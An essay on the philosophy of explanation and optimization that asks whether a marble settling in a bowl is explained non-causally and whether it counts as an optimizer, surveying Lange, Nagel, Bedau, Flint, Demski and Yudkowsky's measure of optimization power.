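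Lange treats a drop of liquid in much the same way. A weightless drop is in stable equilibrium when it is a sphere, because a sphere has the smallest surface area for its volume. For example, a cube of 1 cubic centimetre has a surface area of 6 square centimetres, while a sphere of the same volume has about 4.84. Lange suggests that this mathematical fact doesn't make the whole explanation distinctively mathematical, since a small surface area matters because of the forces between the molecules.

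Lange also distinguishes two explanations of cicadas' life cycles. Some biologists think cicadas emerge after a prime number of years because this helps them avoid predators with their own cycles. A 12-year cicada that once coincides with a 4-year predator will meet it at every emergence, while a 13-year cicada will meet it only every 52 years. Mathematics explains why a prime cycle reduces these meetings. But the explanation of why cicadas *have* prime cycles relies on natural selection, and Lange counts it as causal.

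A defender of the attractor account could try to build the forces into the question. Lange allows a mathematical explanation to take some physical facts for granted, if we understand them as part of the arrangement we are asking about. So we could ask why a marble that obeys dx/dt = −k(x − b), with k positive, gets as close as we like to b, and the answer would be purely mathematical.

But Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, point out that we could do this with many ordinary causal explanations. Suppose we take for granted that light travels in straight lines, that the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, and that a vertical flagpole has height h. The length l of its shadow then follows from tan θ = h/l. The sun and the flagpole still cause the shadow, even though we have moved the facts about them from the answer into the question.

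### Explanations that run backwards

Craver and Povich's main objection is that Lange's account lets explanations run in the wrong direction. If Mary shared her strawberries equally among her three children, she didn't have 23, because 3 doesn't divide 23. This reasoning is valid and uses the same arithmetic as before, but the equal sharing is only good evidence that she didn't have 23 and doesn't explain why.

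We can reverse the other examples too. If a pendulum has only two equilibria, we can infer that it isn't a double pendulum, but to explain why it isn't, we would have to say how someone built it. Likewise, when a marble rests in a smooth bowl under gravity alone, we can infer that the surface is level there, but the marble's position doesn't explain the bowl's shape.

Mathematics works equally well in both directions, so Craver and Povich argue that facts about the natural world must determine which direction is explanatory. Lange replied in 2018, according to Povich's *Modality and constitution in distinctively mathematical explanations*, that the empirical facts in his examples differ in kind from those in the reversed ones. Craver and Povich had already considered a similar reply, that having 23 strawberries is part of the mother's task, while sharing them equally isn't part of what it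 is to have some other number. They answer that we can write almost anything into a question, such as why Terry doesn't have a certain knot in "the shoelace he untied". The question now includes the fact that he untied it, but that fact still doesn't explain which knot he had.

This shows that mathematics explains the equilibria only together with other facts, but those facts need not be causal. Craver and Povich mention a pile of sand, whose mass we explain by adding up the masses of its grains. The grains' masses make up the pile's mass rather than causing it. The pendulum may be similar. Having two rods doesn't produce four equilibria at some later time, because having those equilibria is part of what it is to be a pendulum of that kind under gravity. So Lange may well have a non-causal explanation of how many equilibria there are, even if it isn't purely mathematical.

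### Bacteria that stay for life

Suárez and Deulofeu defend a version of the attractor account in biology. Their main opponents are the "new mechanists", who think we explain a phenomenon by describing the parts of the mechanism that produces it, what each part does, and how they work together. An explanation that doesn't do this is non-mechanistic, but it may still be causal, since Potochnik's short answer about her coffee cites the temperature of the room without describing how heat leaves the cup.

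Their example is Blaser and Kirschner's model of lifelong bacteria, whose persistence looks like a puzzle for evolutionary theory. A strain that exploits its host more than the others do might be expected to spread until the association breaks down, or newcomers might replace the residents. For *Helicobacter pylori*, the model tracks five quantities: the bacteria in the stomach's mucus, the bacteria attached to its lining, the nutrients available to them, the molecules they use to influence the host, and the host's immune response. The number of bacteria in the mucus, M, changes at the rate

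dM/dt = gNM − μM − aM(K − A) + dA

Here N is the supply of nutrients, A is the number of attached bacteria, K is the number the lining can hold, and the other letters are fixed rates. The four terms represent growth, losses when the stomach sheds mucus, movement to free places on the lining, and movement back into the mucus.

Suárez and Deulofeu think that such equations explain persistence only once we treat host and microbe as players in a game who have reached an evolutionarily stable strategy. Evolutionary stability is a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In one of their examples, two stag hunters get 3 each and two hare hunters get 2 each. If a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the stag hunter gets nothing and the hare hunter gets 3. When everyone hunts stags, nobody gains by switching alone, so hunting stags is a Nash equilibrium.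 But it isn't evolutionarily stable, because if 1% of the population hunts hares, hare hunters average 2.99 and stag hunters 2.97, and hare hunting spreads.

Suárez and Deulofeu call the bacterial explanation structural because it relies on how the equilibria of cells, tissue and the host population protect one another. The model implies that the balance will return or the association will collapse, but not how. The same explanation could apply to other microbes that interact with their hosts through quite different molecules.

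This is a good argument that the explanation is non-mechanistic. Their claim that it is also non-causal depends partly on the idea that no intervention could leave the system intact, but the equation for M gives another example of one that does. Suppose the lining is full with 100 attached bacteria (in thousands), and the rates, which are invented, are d = 0.1, gN = 0.4 and μ = 0.6. Then M settles at 10/(0.6 − 0.4) = 50. If the stomach sheds mucus faster, raising μ to 0.9, while the nutrients and attached bacteria are held fixed, the bacteria persist in smaller numbers, with M settling at 20.

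They also argue that each level affects the others, whereas causation runs only one way. But the two masses on springs also affected each other, and we could test each direction by holding one mass and watching the other. Feedback between levels may likewise involve causes in both directions.

Suárez and Deulofeu say that causal stories about why such associations persist are "neither required, nor explanatory in themselves". If a causal story has to describe a mechanism, they may be right that we don't need one. Woodward's account doesn't require a mechanism either.

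### Networks and ice cream

The idea of a structural explanation comes from the philosopher Philippe Huneman. He thinks that in such explanations the mathematics is the source of the dependence between things in the world, and doesn't just represent it. His topological explanations rely on how the parts of a system are connected.

Suárez and Deulofeu give the example of the human immune system, whose network is shaped like a bow tie. Many pathways lead into a small core and many lead out of it. The core contains CD4+ T-cells, which no other cells there can replace, so the whole system is vulnerable to an attack on them. We can explain this vulnerability without describing the molecules involved.

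Again, this shows that the explanation is non-mechanistic. It may also be non-causal if it explains why the system is *vulnerable*, since that vulnerability seems to consist partly in how the system is connected. But if it explains why a particular patient's immune system failed, the attack and the lack of a replacement both made a difference to what happened later.

Huneman's other example is two ice-cream vendors who stand side by side in the middle of a beach. Suppose the beach is 100 metres long, the customers are evenly spread, and each customer goes to the nearer vendor. When both vendors are in the middle, each gets half the customers. If one moves to the 40-metre mark, that vendor gets only the customers up to the 45-metre mark, or 45%. Standing in the middle is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and Huneman thinks this explains why the vendors are there, however they make their decisions.

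But suppose the council had painted two pitches in the middle and fined anyone who sold ice cream elsewhere. The middle would still be a Nash equilibrium if we ignored the fines, but the vendors would be there because of the council. The equilibrium explains where the vendors stand only if they respond to their sales in some way, though we may not need to know how.

### One form for causal and non-causal explanations

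Some philosophers think that causal and non-causal explanations work in the same way. Alexander Reutlinger, and Lina Jansson and Juha Saatsi, propose that both show how the thing being explained would have been different if something else had been. Jha and colleagues note that this account can cover mathematical explanations without Lange's strong commitment to mathematical constraints on the world. Pincock, in *Mathematics and Explanation*, calls a theory monist if it holds that all legitimate explanations are legitimate for the same reason. *The Problem of Extra-Mathematical Explanation* describes Woodward's theory as a promising basis for a general theory of this kind, partly because it can account for why some explanations are better than others.

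The examples fit this form well. With 24 strawberries, the mother would have succeeded. With one rod instead of two, the pendulum's configurations would form a circle, which guarantees only two equilibria, at the highest and lowest points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* gives the example of the Kirkwood gaps, regions of the asteroid belt that are almost empty because an asteroid that starts there is very likely to leave. Jupiter's gravity causes this instability, so if Jupiter had a different orbit, the gaps would be elsewhere.

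In each case, we can ask separately whether the dependence is causal. Moving the bowl changes where the marble later comes to rest, which looks causal. Taking a rod off the pendulum changes how many equilibria it has, but that change seems to be part of turning it into a different kind of pendulum.

Lange could object that this shows only that the mother would have succeeded with 24 strawberries, not that she was bound to fail with 23. But "she would have failed with 23 however she shared them out" is also a statement about what would have happened. It covers changes that make no difference to the outcome, just as "the marble would have ended up here from anywhere inside the rim" does.

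If this approach is right, it matters less whether we call the marble's equilibrium explanation causal. Both sides can say that the resting place depends on the slope and friction, not on where inside the rim the marble started. Their explanations need to include that dependence because the attractor and its basin don't determine it, as we saw with the two devices controlled by a dial.

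## Does settling into an attractor make a system an optimizer?

A good explanation of where the marble settles has to mention the slope and the friction. We may need less information to decide whether the marble and its bowl are *optimizing*, since a system can pass a popular test just by ending up in the same few states from many starting points. Philosophers tried a similar test for goal-directed behaviour in the mid-20th century, and a ball in a bowl passed it.

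### Goals without intentions

The earlier test grew out of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. A homing missile turns when its target turns, and a thermostat switches off the heating when a room is warm enough. Philosophers including Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel wanted to say what such machines have in common with living things, without attributing intentions to the machines. As Tugby explains in *Teleology* (2024), they relied on two features of behaviour. Behaviour is *plastic* if the system can reach its goal from different starting positions or by different paths, and *persistent* if the system compensates for disturbances.

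One of Nagel's examples is the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90%. If the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it.

Nagel also gave a formal version. Suppose a system is in its goal state, and we change one part in a way that would take it out of that state if the other parts stayed the same. If the other parts then change in a way that brings the system back, it is "directively organized" towards the goal. The more such changes it can compensate for, the more directively organized it is.

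A marble in a bowl reaches the bottom from many directions (plasticity) and goes back there after a push (persistence). Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, uses it as a counterexample to the view that these two properties are enough for goal-directedness, because he thinks nobody would say that the marble really has a goal. Nagel himself had admitted that if they were enough, "well nigh all processes" would be goal-directed and the concept would be superfluous.

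We could accept that the ball is goal-directed. Tugby asks why we shouldn't say that it is goal-directed to a lesser degree than a homing missile, since plasticity and persistence come in degrees. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and his colleague Arturo Rosenblueth counted a magnetic compass as goal-directed, so they seem to have been comfortable with such cases.

Bedau objects to the idea that a system has a goal only if someone takes an interest in where it ends up, because there are probably undiscovered forms of life whose goals interest nobody. Someone caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl also doesn't give the marble a goal.

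Nagel chose instead to add a condition that would exclude the ball.

### Does Nagel's condition exclude the ball?

Nagel required the variables that control a system to be independent of each other, or "orthogonal". Within certain limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. His example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and spread outwards as it speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. If we disconnect the governor, the engine can run at any speed with the arms at any spread, because no law of nature connects the two.

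The marble seems to fail this test. In the model of the bowl, the force pushing it back is proportional to its distance from the bottom, so a marble at 10 cm can't be subject to the force that acts on one at 5 cm.

However, it isn't clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau considers six ways to clarify or repair the condition, and finds that each one includes some systems without goals, excludes some systems with goals, or does both.

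| Proposed condition | Problem |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | Lets in a marble in a bowl that waves are rocking on a pond |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | Lets in a steel pendulum with a magnet under it |
| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | Shuts out the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the blood |
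| Disturbing forces are independent of restoring forces | Shuts out most systems with goals, because they keep the two in balance |
| The two are independent except for the balance that the system itself brings about | Lets in the marble, because the bowl helps bring about the balance |
| The causal link between the two is not simple and direct | Lets in a pendulum with needlessly complicated links |

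Nagel eventually required that the system itself bring about the balance, to exclude cases in which the laws of nature guarantee it. But the laws alone don't guarantee the marble's return, because if we slice off the sides of the bowl, nothing drives a marble at 10 cm back to the middle. The bowl's shape plays roughly the same role as the governor's hitch.

Bedau seems to be right about this. Whether Nagel's condition excludes the marble depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold the shape of the bowl fixed, the marble's position determines the force on it, so the marble fails the condition. If we let the shape vary, position and force are independent, and the marble meets the condition, as the steam engine does.

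Other philosophers required negative feedback, in which a system detects the effect of what it has done and adjusts. Tugby says that balls in bowls clearly don't do this. But if an air conditioner heats or cools a well-insulated room at a rate proportional to the gap between the room's temperature and the set temperature, the room's temperature follows the marble's equation, as the coffee's did. The air conditioner differs from the marble in having a separate sensor, which we could disconnect while leaving the heater in place. That is a fact about its construction, which we can't discover from the attractor and the basin.

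Bedau concludes that no condition on how a system moves can distinguish systems that have goals from those that don't. He thinks the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom doesn't benefit anything. If an animal had a small bowl and marble in its head that it used to keep its balance, the marble would move exactly as it would in a bowl on a kitchen table, but it would be part of a goal-directed system. Bedau proposes benefit only as a necessary condition for having a goal.

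That is plausible for goals but less so for optimizing. A computer that minimizes a function nobody cares about is still minimizing it.

More recent accounts build on the older ones. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) follows Nagel and argues that its "field theory" can treat polarized light from the sky as directing a dung beetle without attributing intentions to the light. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe goals as "transient attractors", but they don't think convergence is enough. They also require, for example, that the system initiate an action in relation to the goal.

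### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint begins *The ground of optimization* (2020) by asking what a computer program that minimizes a function has in common with a team building a house. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back the next day. Likewise, the program can still arrive at the right answer if someone changes its current estimate while it is running.

Flint's definition has four parts:

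- The *configuration space* contains all the possible arrangements of the whole physical system, including whatever does the work. For the program, this means arrangements of the computer's atoms, not just the numbers it is working on.
- The *basin of attraction* means the same as it did for the marble.
- The *target configuration set* is a smaller set within the basin, towards which the system tends to move. It may contain one configuration or many.
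- *Perturbations* are changes to the system while it is on its way. An optimizing system keeps heading for the same target set despite some of them.

His program finds the square root of 2 by minimizing (x² − 2)². At each step, it replaces its estimate x with

x − 0.004x(x² − 2)

If the first estimate is 1, the program reaches about 1.29 after 100 steps and 1.41 after 300. If we then overwrite the estimate with 5, the program returns to about 1.42 after another 300 steps.

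Not every first estimate leads to √2, although Flint says that any number will do. The function has two minima, and a first estimate of −1 leads to the other one, −√2. An estimate of 0 stays at 0, like a marble on the ridge between them. Any estimate more than about 22.4 from zero overshoots so far that it gets further away with every step. These exceptions don't undermine the definition, since Flint says that every basin has an edge.

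Here are his verdicts on some other systems.

| System | Optimizing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes | It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even after a push |
| The same ball with a robot that has the job of getting it to the bottom | Yes, more robustly | The robot can also lift the ball over a barrier |
| Moving billiard balls | No | If we move one ball, they come to rest in a different arrangement |
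| Satellite in orbit | No | After a push, it stays in its new orbit |
| Tree | Yes | It grows to full size from a seed, and can regrow from a stump |
| Bottle of water with a cap | No | A water molecule outside the bottle doesn't go back in |
| The whole universe | No, or only very weakly | The target set contains nearly all possible configurations |

The robot makes the system more robust in some ways and more fragile in others. Reversing one sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest.

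We can't separate the tree into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized, as we can with the robot and ball. Even the DNA can't be singled out as the optimizer, because it does nothing without the rest of the cell, and damaging it in a few cells hardly affects how the tree grows.

The bottle cap example comes from the AI researcher Daniel Filan, who used it against definitions that count a system as an optimizer if it keeps the world in a small set of states. A cap keeps water molecules in a tiny part of the space they could otherwise occupy, but it would be silly to call it an optimizer. On Flint's definition, the water has to move from a larger set of states into a smaller one. In the bottle, the two sets are the same, because the water stays in only if it is already there.

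Flint says that the satellite isn't an optimizing system, but later in the essay he uses a satellite as an example of a *limit cycle*, a loop that a system settles into. His first claim is right because, as with the marble in the frictionless bowl, nothing brings the satellite back to its old path after a push. A pendulum clock does have a limit cycle, because its mechanism restores the normal swing after a small push.

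### Why Flint accepts the ball

Nagel tried to exclude the ball, but Flint includes it because he looks at where the whole system goes, and doesn't require a mind or even a part that does the optimizing. He also thinks optimization comes in degrees. The ball is robust to changes in its position and speed, but not to a barrier across the slope or to being replaced with a cube. Adding the robot widens the range of disturbances the system can withstand, and Flint sees no sharp line between the two cases.

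This is close to Tugby's suggestion about degrees of goal-directedness, but it is easier to defend because Flint doesn't say that the ball has a goal. He treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems, and he counts the tree as an optimizing system but not as an agent. So Bedau's complaint that the marble has no real goal doesn't count against Flint's definition.

Flint also avoids what Tugby considers the most serious problem for accounts like Nagel's. A missile that chases a decoy never hits the plane, though hitting the plane was its goal. From its behaviour alone, it is hard to say why the plane was the goal and the decoy wasn't. We could say that the missile would have hit the plane without the decoy, but such claims don't always match a system's goal. A dog that paws at a door because it wants to get out may feel the cold when the door opens and decide to stay in. Flint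 can say that the decoy took the system outside its basin, without having to say what the missile's goal was.

### Is it only a new name for an attractor?

A reviewer whose comments appear below Flint's essay complains that he has merely redefined "attractor" and that the clause about perturbations is redundant. The marble rolls back from any point in the basin, so it will roll back after a push to 5 cm if it is still inside the basin.

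Flint accepts the first point, noting in the essay that dynamical systems theory already has a name for what he is describing. The reviewer is also right about a single push, but repeated pushes are different. Suppose we push the marble 0.3 cm outwards once a second, in a bowl whose rim is 12 cm from the centre. If k = 1 per second, the marble rolls most of the way back between pushes and never gets more than about 0.5 cm from the bottom. If the syrup is a hundred times as thick, the marble hardly moves between pushes, and the 51st push takes it over the rim. Both bowls have the same attractor and basin, but the first system is much more robust, so we also need to know how quickly a system recovers to tell how well it resists continuing disturbances.

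The reviewer's larger complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer argues that if we worry about optimization in general, we have to include bacteria that optimize for infection and runaway global warming that optimizes for heat, although these dangers have little in common with those of AI. This is a good reason not to treat every optimizing system as an agent. Flint agrees that agents are a narrower group, but he doesn't say exactly what else makes a system an agent.

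### How small is a small target?

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, so we need a way to compare their sizes. We can't count the states, because even a hundredth of a centimetre contains infinitely many positions.

We can use length instead. In the slice through the bowl, the basin is 24 cm wide and the target, within 0.01 cm of the bottom on either side, is 0.02 cm wide, which is 1,200 times smaller. *Optimization*, by Dovetail, a group that researches the theory of agents, proposes measuring optimization in bits when we can assign probabilities to the states. If every starting position in the slice is equally likely, a factor of 1,200 is about 10 bits, or ten halvings. If we use the area of the whole bowl instead of a slice, the factor is 1.44 million, or about 20 bits, so the measurement doubles even though the marble moves in the same way.

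If we take literally Flint's instruction to describe the whole physical system, a more serious difficulty arises. A 5-gram marble that sinks 5 cm through the syrup gives off about 0.0025 joules of heat. At room temperature, this multiplies the number of ways the molecules can share their energy by about e^(6 × 10¹⁷), a number with hundreds of quadrillions of digits. A factor of 1,200 is negligible by comparison, so the system as a whole ends up in a much *larger* set of states than it started in.

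Flint does not count the universe as an optimizer because nearly all its possible configurations are in the target set. The same is true of the marble, the bowl and the syrup together, since nearly all the ways to distribute their energy leave the marble at the bottom, and of a cup of coffee and the room it cools in. The marble qualifies if we describe it only by its position, and the coffee if we describe it only by its temperature, but neither qualifies if we describe every molecule involved.

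Flint notes that a ball in a valley moves toward its target "along some dimensions but not others". That reply seems right, and we were asking only about the marble's position. But it means that whether a system is optimizing depends on which of its features we choose to describe.

### Can we call any outcome the target?

After the billiard balls stop, we could declare that their exact arrangement was the target all along. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* compares this to the claim that, whatever choices someone makes, there is some utility function that those choices maximize. Dovetail doesn't consider this objection a serious challenge, but expects a good definition to deal with it.

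Flint's definition deals with this case well. If we move one ball while the others are still rolling, the balls stop in a different arrangement, so the original arrangement wasn't a target in his sense.

A broader target, such as "all the balls are at rest", is a bigger problem for Flint's definition. Friction brings the balls to rest from any starting arrangement, even if we interfere, so the billiard table counts as an optimizing system after all. Flint accepted this when a reader pointed it out. He could hardly object that the target is too broad, because he lets the tree's target include every shape that a full-grown tree can take.

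The definition therefore applies to a system together with a target, which makes optimizing systems very common. A kitchen knife that nobody sharpens goes blunt however sharp it was at first, so it counts as an optimizing system with bluntness as its target. We could count only targets that someone cares about, but then we would face Bedau's objections to making goals depend on human interest.

### A program that solves for the answer

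Flint's definition also requires a process that takes time and can recover from mistakes. Some programs that clearly do optimization don't work like that. Suppose we want the value of x that minimizes

f(x) = x² − 6x + 10

One program finds the derivative, 2x − 6, sets it to zero and solves for x. It gets 3 without trying any other value. If we change the stored 6 to 8 halfway through the calculation, the program returns 4, and nothing corrects the error.

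A program that moves downhill step by step also returns 4, as the algebraic program does, if we change the 6 to 8 in its stored formula. But if we leave the formula alone and change the program's current estimate, it goes back to 3. We can't do this to the algebraic program because it has no current estimate.

If we look only at where the algebraic program stores its answer, the program counts as an optimizer, because that part of the memory may contain anything beforehand and contains 3 afterwards. But a program that prints 3 without calculating anything would count too. So the definition either excludes a program that does optimization or includes one that doesn't.

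Flint accepts that he uses "optimization" somewhat differently from other people. He is interested in systems that get back on track when something pushes them off, which the algebraic program does not do. He is entitled to study those systems, but his definition misses the fact that both programs return 3 because 3 minimizes the function.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* helps explain what has gone wrong. He thinks people use "optimizer" for two different things. A *selection* process can try many options, evaluate each one and output the best it finds. A *control* process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't fly several routes and then choose the best.

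The algebraic program isn't a selection process, because it never tries any options. It seems closer to what Demski calls pure control, a limiting case in which the optimizer has to output a single option without testing any. The optimizer may still have some information about the function, such as its source code. Demski also suspects that guided missiles mostly steer by formulas instead of searching through possible routes.

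Demski thinks we judge control from the outside, by how well it works. On this view, it doesn't matter that the algebraic program would fail to recover from interference, but we have to say what we are comparing its answer with. We can inspect the alternatives in a selection process, but a controller takes only one path, so its alternatives are hypothetical and it is less clear what would have happened without optimization.

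Demski was responding to work on mesa-optimizers, which are trained AI systems that carry out optimization themselves. Its definition of an optimizer covers only systems that search through options internally and score them by an explicitly represented objective. This excludes marbles and bottle caps, but also thermostats and plants. Demski thinks the definition leaves out too much, since a plant can achieve complicated things in a complicated environment without any search. Chess programs fit both of his categories, because they have one chance to win each game but choose their moves by searching through many possibilities.

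The marble also takes only one path, so we would have to judge it as a controller. It would be a poor one because, like a bottle cap, it has no sensors and nothing to steer with. Demski suggests someone could invent a measure of "control power" that gives bottle caps a very low score and thermostats a high one.

### Boring optimizers

Researchers still disagree about how to define optimization, but some count the ball as an optimizer, as Flint does. *Defining optimization* has a section on attractors as "boring optimization", which says that most attempts at a definition will include any system that moves towards an attractor, although people are usually interested in optimization because it seems surprising or impressive. Dovetail tends to accept that attractors are optimizers and to treat agents as the more interesting kind. It says that agents are "trying" to make changes, while a ball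 rolling into a valley isn't. This distinction rests mostly on the idea of "trying", which is roughly what Nagel and the others had hoped to explain.

In 2026, someone asked on the forum LessWrong where to draw the line between systems that really optimize and systems that we only describe that way. The reply, in *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, calls this an open research question. It says that, roughly, a system is more like an optimizer the more reliably it reaches a target regardless of starting conditions and obstacles. For example, AlphaGo always plays to win at Go, while a language model trained only to predict text may do something completely different if we change the prompt.

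By this standard, the marble does well on starting conditions, at least inside the rim, but badly on obstacles, since a piece of chewing gum is enough to stop it.

### Classifying a system without naming causes

Flint borrows the attractor account's idea that we can describe a system by where it ends up and how many starting points lead there. He uses this to classify systems, whereas Sober wanted to explain a system's state. We can apply Flint's definition without knowing what moves the ball, which could be gravity, a magnet or a robot.

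This makes the definition convenient for comparing things as different as trees and computers. But it also groups together some systems that respond differently to interventions. For example, the two devices with a dial can be equally good optimizing systems, even though locking the bowl in place moves the marble in only one of them.

A feature can also help classify a system as an optimizer without explaining the outcome. The idle robotic arm doesn't explain why our marble is at the bottom of the bowl, but it makes the system more robust, since it would have fetched the marble from the floor if it had fallen there.

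Flint is also reluctant to say which part of a system does the optimizing. Filan asked whether a person's liver optimizes for the person's income, since nobody can earn money for long without a liver. Flint replies that the question has no answer in general, just as we can't say whether a planet or its star is "doing the orbiting".

However, one of his ways of comparing optimizing systems requires knowing more than the attractor and the basin. A system is *retargetable* if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few memory registers could make the robot take an object somewhere else. To give a tree differently shaped leaves, we would have to change the genes in all its cells at once. For a ball in a valley, there is generally no such microscopic change. To find out how retargetable a system is, we have to know what its target depends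 on.

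## Do tests of what makes a difference separate optimizers from marbles?

To find out what a system's target depends on, we have to change something and see whether the target moves. Researchers have based several definitions of optimization and agency on such tests, but they disagree about what to change, and the marble does much better on some of the tests than on others.

### How many bits does a marble score?

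Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures an optimization process by how small a target it hits. We rank the possible outcomes from best to worst and work out what share of them are at least as good as the one that occurred. The optimization power in bits is

−log₂(share of outcomes at least as good)

so each extra bit halves the size of the target.

For the marble, we can rank positions by how close they are to the bottom. If we count every position inside the rim equally, this gives the same 10 bits as Dovetail's measure. But this ranking comes from us, not from the marble. If we instead ranked positions by how close they are to the rim, almost every position would rank at least as high as the bottom, and the marble would score close to 0.

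The ranking also helps with the heat in the syrup, which was a problem for Flint's definition. In Yudkowsky's example, a switch determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing the switch into the right position requires shedding one bit of entropy, perhaps as a photon of waste heat, but nobody cares about the photon. Likewise, we can rank outcomes by the marble's position and ignore the syrup's molecules.

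Counting every position equally is another choice. Yudkowsky wants the baseline to describe how probable each outcome is "in the absence of optimization", so the baseline depends on whether the marble's roll is optimization, which is the question we were trying to answer. If it is, we should leave the roll out of the baseline, and the marble scores about 10 bits. If it isn't, the baseline is where marbles in bowls ordinarily come to rest, and the marble scores 0. Here are the scores for a marble within 0.01 cm of the bottom on several baselines.

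| Baseline | Share of outcomes at least as good | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A random position inside the rim | 1 in 1,200 | 10.2 bits |
| A random position along a 4-metre slice of the kitchen | 1 in 20,000 | 14.3 bits |
| The same bowl without friction, at a random moment after a random release | About 1 in 215 | 7.7 bits |
| The same bowl with friction, a minute after a random release | Nearly all | 0 bits |

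The marble does the same thing in every row. One reader objected in a comment on the post that the measure seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem space, and the first two rows support this.

*[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* reprints a LessWrong wiki summary that suggests a more definite baseline, which is how improbable it is that the process's goals would be fulfilled "if that process were not present". But "the process" could mean the bowl or the marble, and the score depends on which we remove. If we replace the bowl with a flat tray of syrup, the marble stays where someone put it, so the score for a random release is 10.2 bits. If we remove the marble, no marble can be at the bottom, so the share of outcomes as good as the actual one is zero and the score is infinite.

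A score of 10 bits can still be useful if we state what we are comparing the outcome with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott 2023) compares optimization with information, which was a vague idea until Claude Shannon showed how to measure it in bits. The number of bits in a message also depends on a baseline, which is how probable the message was beforehand. But even if we state the baseline, we can't use the score to show that the marble is an optimizer.

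A high score also isn't always evidence of an optimizer. Another reader pointed out that if any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against there being one, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 tries.

The measure also doesn't account for how hard the target was to find. A third reader compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest of many hills. With the hills turned upside down, the comparison is between a marble in a bowl and a marble that always finds the deepest hollow of an egg tray. The two marbles score the same if their targets take up the same share of the space, even though the second seems far more impressive. Yudkowsky's reply, also on the original LessWrong page of *Measuring Optimization Power*, is that this is a question about effort, which depends on who is searching. A problem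 that one mind can solve with a short program "like water running downhill" may baffle another.

Yudkowsky doesn't think that every high score justifies talking about optimization, however. If a coin always comes up heads, we can say so without adding that heads is its goal. He thinks the idea of optimization is useful when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it. For example, we can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without predicting its moves. We can calculate the marble's position at every moment, so by this criterion we don't need to call it an optimizer.

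But the criterion depends on what the observer knows, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human's movements as we predict a machine's. A child who knew where marbles end up, but not how they move, would have some reason to call the marble an optimizer.

### Hiding a disturbance from the optimizer

In 2022, J Bostock proposed a test on LessWrong that treats the world as a network of causes. We disturb one part of the network, block information about the disturbance from reaching the part we suspect of optimizing, and see whether the disturbance still dies out. If it dies out only when the suspected optimizer can respond, that part was making the difference.

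Suppose a room is at 20 degrees and has a thermostat that turns the heating up as the room gets colder. Someone opens a window for a few minutes, and the temperature falls to 18. At the initial rate, the heating would close 90% of the gap in an hour, and the room's exchange of heat with the outside would close the other 10%. If both rates stay proportional to the gap, the gap is 2e^(−t) degrees after t hours, or 0.10 degrees after three.

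To block the information, we feed the thermostat a recording of the temperature from a day when nobody opened the window. The heating now runs as if the window had stayed shut, and the gap shrinks only as 2e^(−0.1t). After three hours it is still 1.48 degrees, about 15 times as large as when the thermostat reads the actual temperature. The base-2 logarithm of that ratio gives a score of 3.9 bits.

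This comparison accounts for the fact that the room would have recovered slowly by itself. It also gives a sensible score to the robotic arm standing by to fetch our marble. If we nudge the marble up the wall and hide this from the arm, the marble still rolls back, so the arm scores 0 for that disturbance. It would score higher if we threw the marble on the floor.

To apply the test to the marble, we have to divide the system in two and treat the wall of the bowl as the suspected optimizer. If we nudge a resting marble 1 cm to the right, with k = 1 per second, it is 0.05 cm from the bottom after three seconds. If the wall instead pushed as though the marble were still at the bottom, it would give no sideways push, and the marble would stay 1 cm from the bottom in the syrup. The disturbance would then be 20 times larger, so the wall scores 4.3 bits, slightly more than the thermostat.

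We can also divide the system the other way and treat the marble as the optimizer. If we move the bowl 1 cm to the right, the gap between the marble and the bottom is again 0.05 cm after three seconds. If the marble moved as it would have with the bowl left in place, the gap would still be 1 cm. So the marble also scores 4.3 bits, this time for following the bowl.

The thermostat has the same symmetry. If someone turns the dial up by 2 degrees, the room warms until it matches the dial, so we could say that the room is optimizing for agreement with the dial. With this test we don't have to choose a baseline, but we do have to choose a boundary between the optimizer and its surroundings. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint avoids that choice by considering the system as a whole.

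The two systems still differ in practice. We can stop information from reaching the thermostat by disconnecting its sensor. Nothing in the bowl carries information about the marble to the wall, because the wall pushes the marble just by touching it. To make the wall push as if the marble were elsewhere, we would have to replace the wall with a machine. The calculation is equally easy in both cases, so to exclude the marble, we have to add the requirement that the system has a separate channel for information.

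The effect of a disturbance may not "die out" completely. In *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, Weinberger (2025) argues that feedback typically doesn't keep a variable constant, though engineers and biologists often think it does. If the weather turns 10 degrees colder and stays cold, the room with our thermostat settles at 19 degrees instead of 20, because the heating works harder only while the room is too cold. Without the thermostat's response, the room would settle at 10. The thermostat therefore reduces the effect of a lasting disturbance to a tenth of its size. If we intervened to hold the room at exactly 20 degrees, the thermostat would have nothing to respond to.

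### A trapdoor at the bottom of the bowl

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe stops the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

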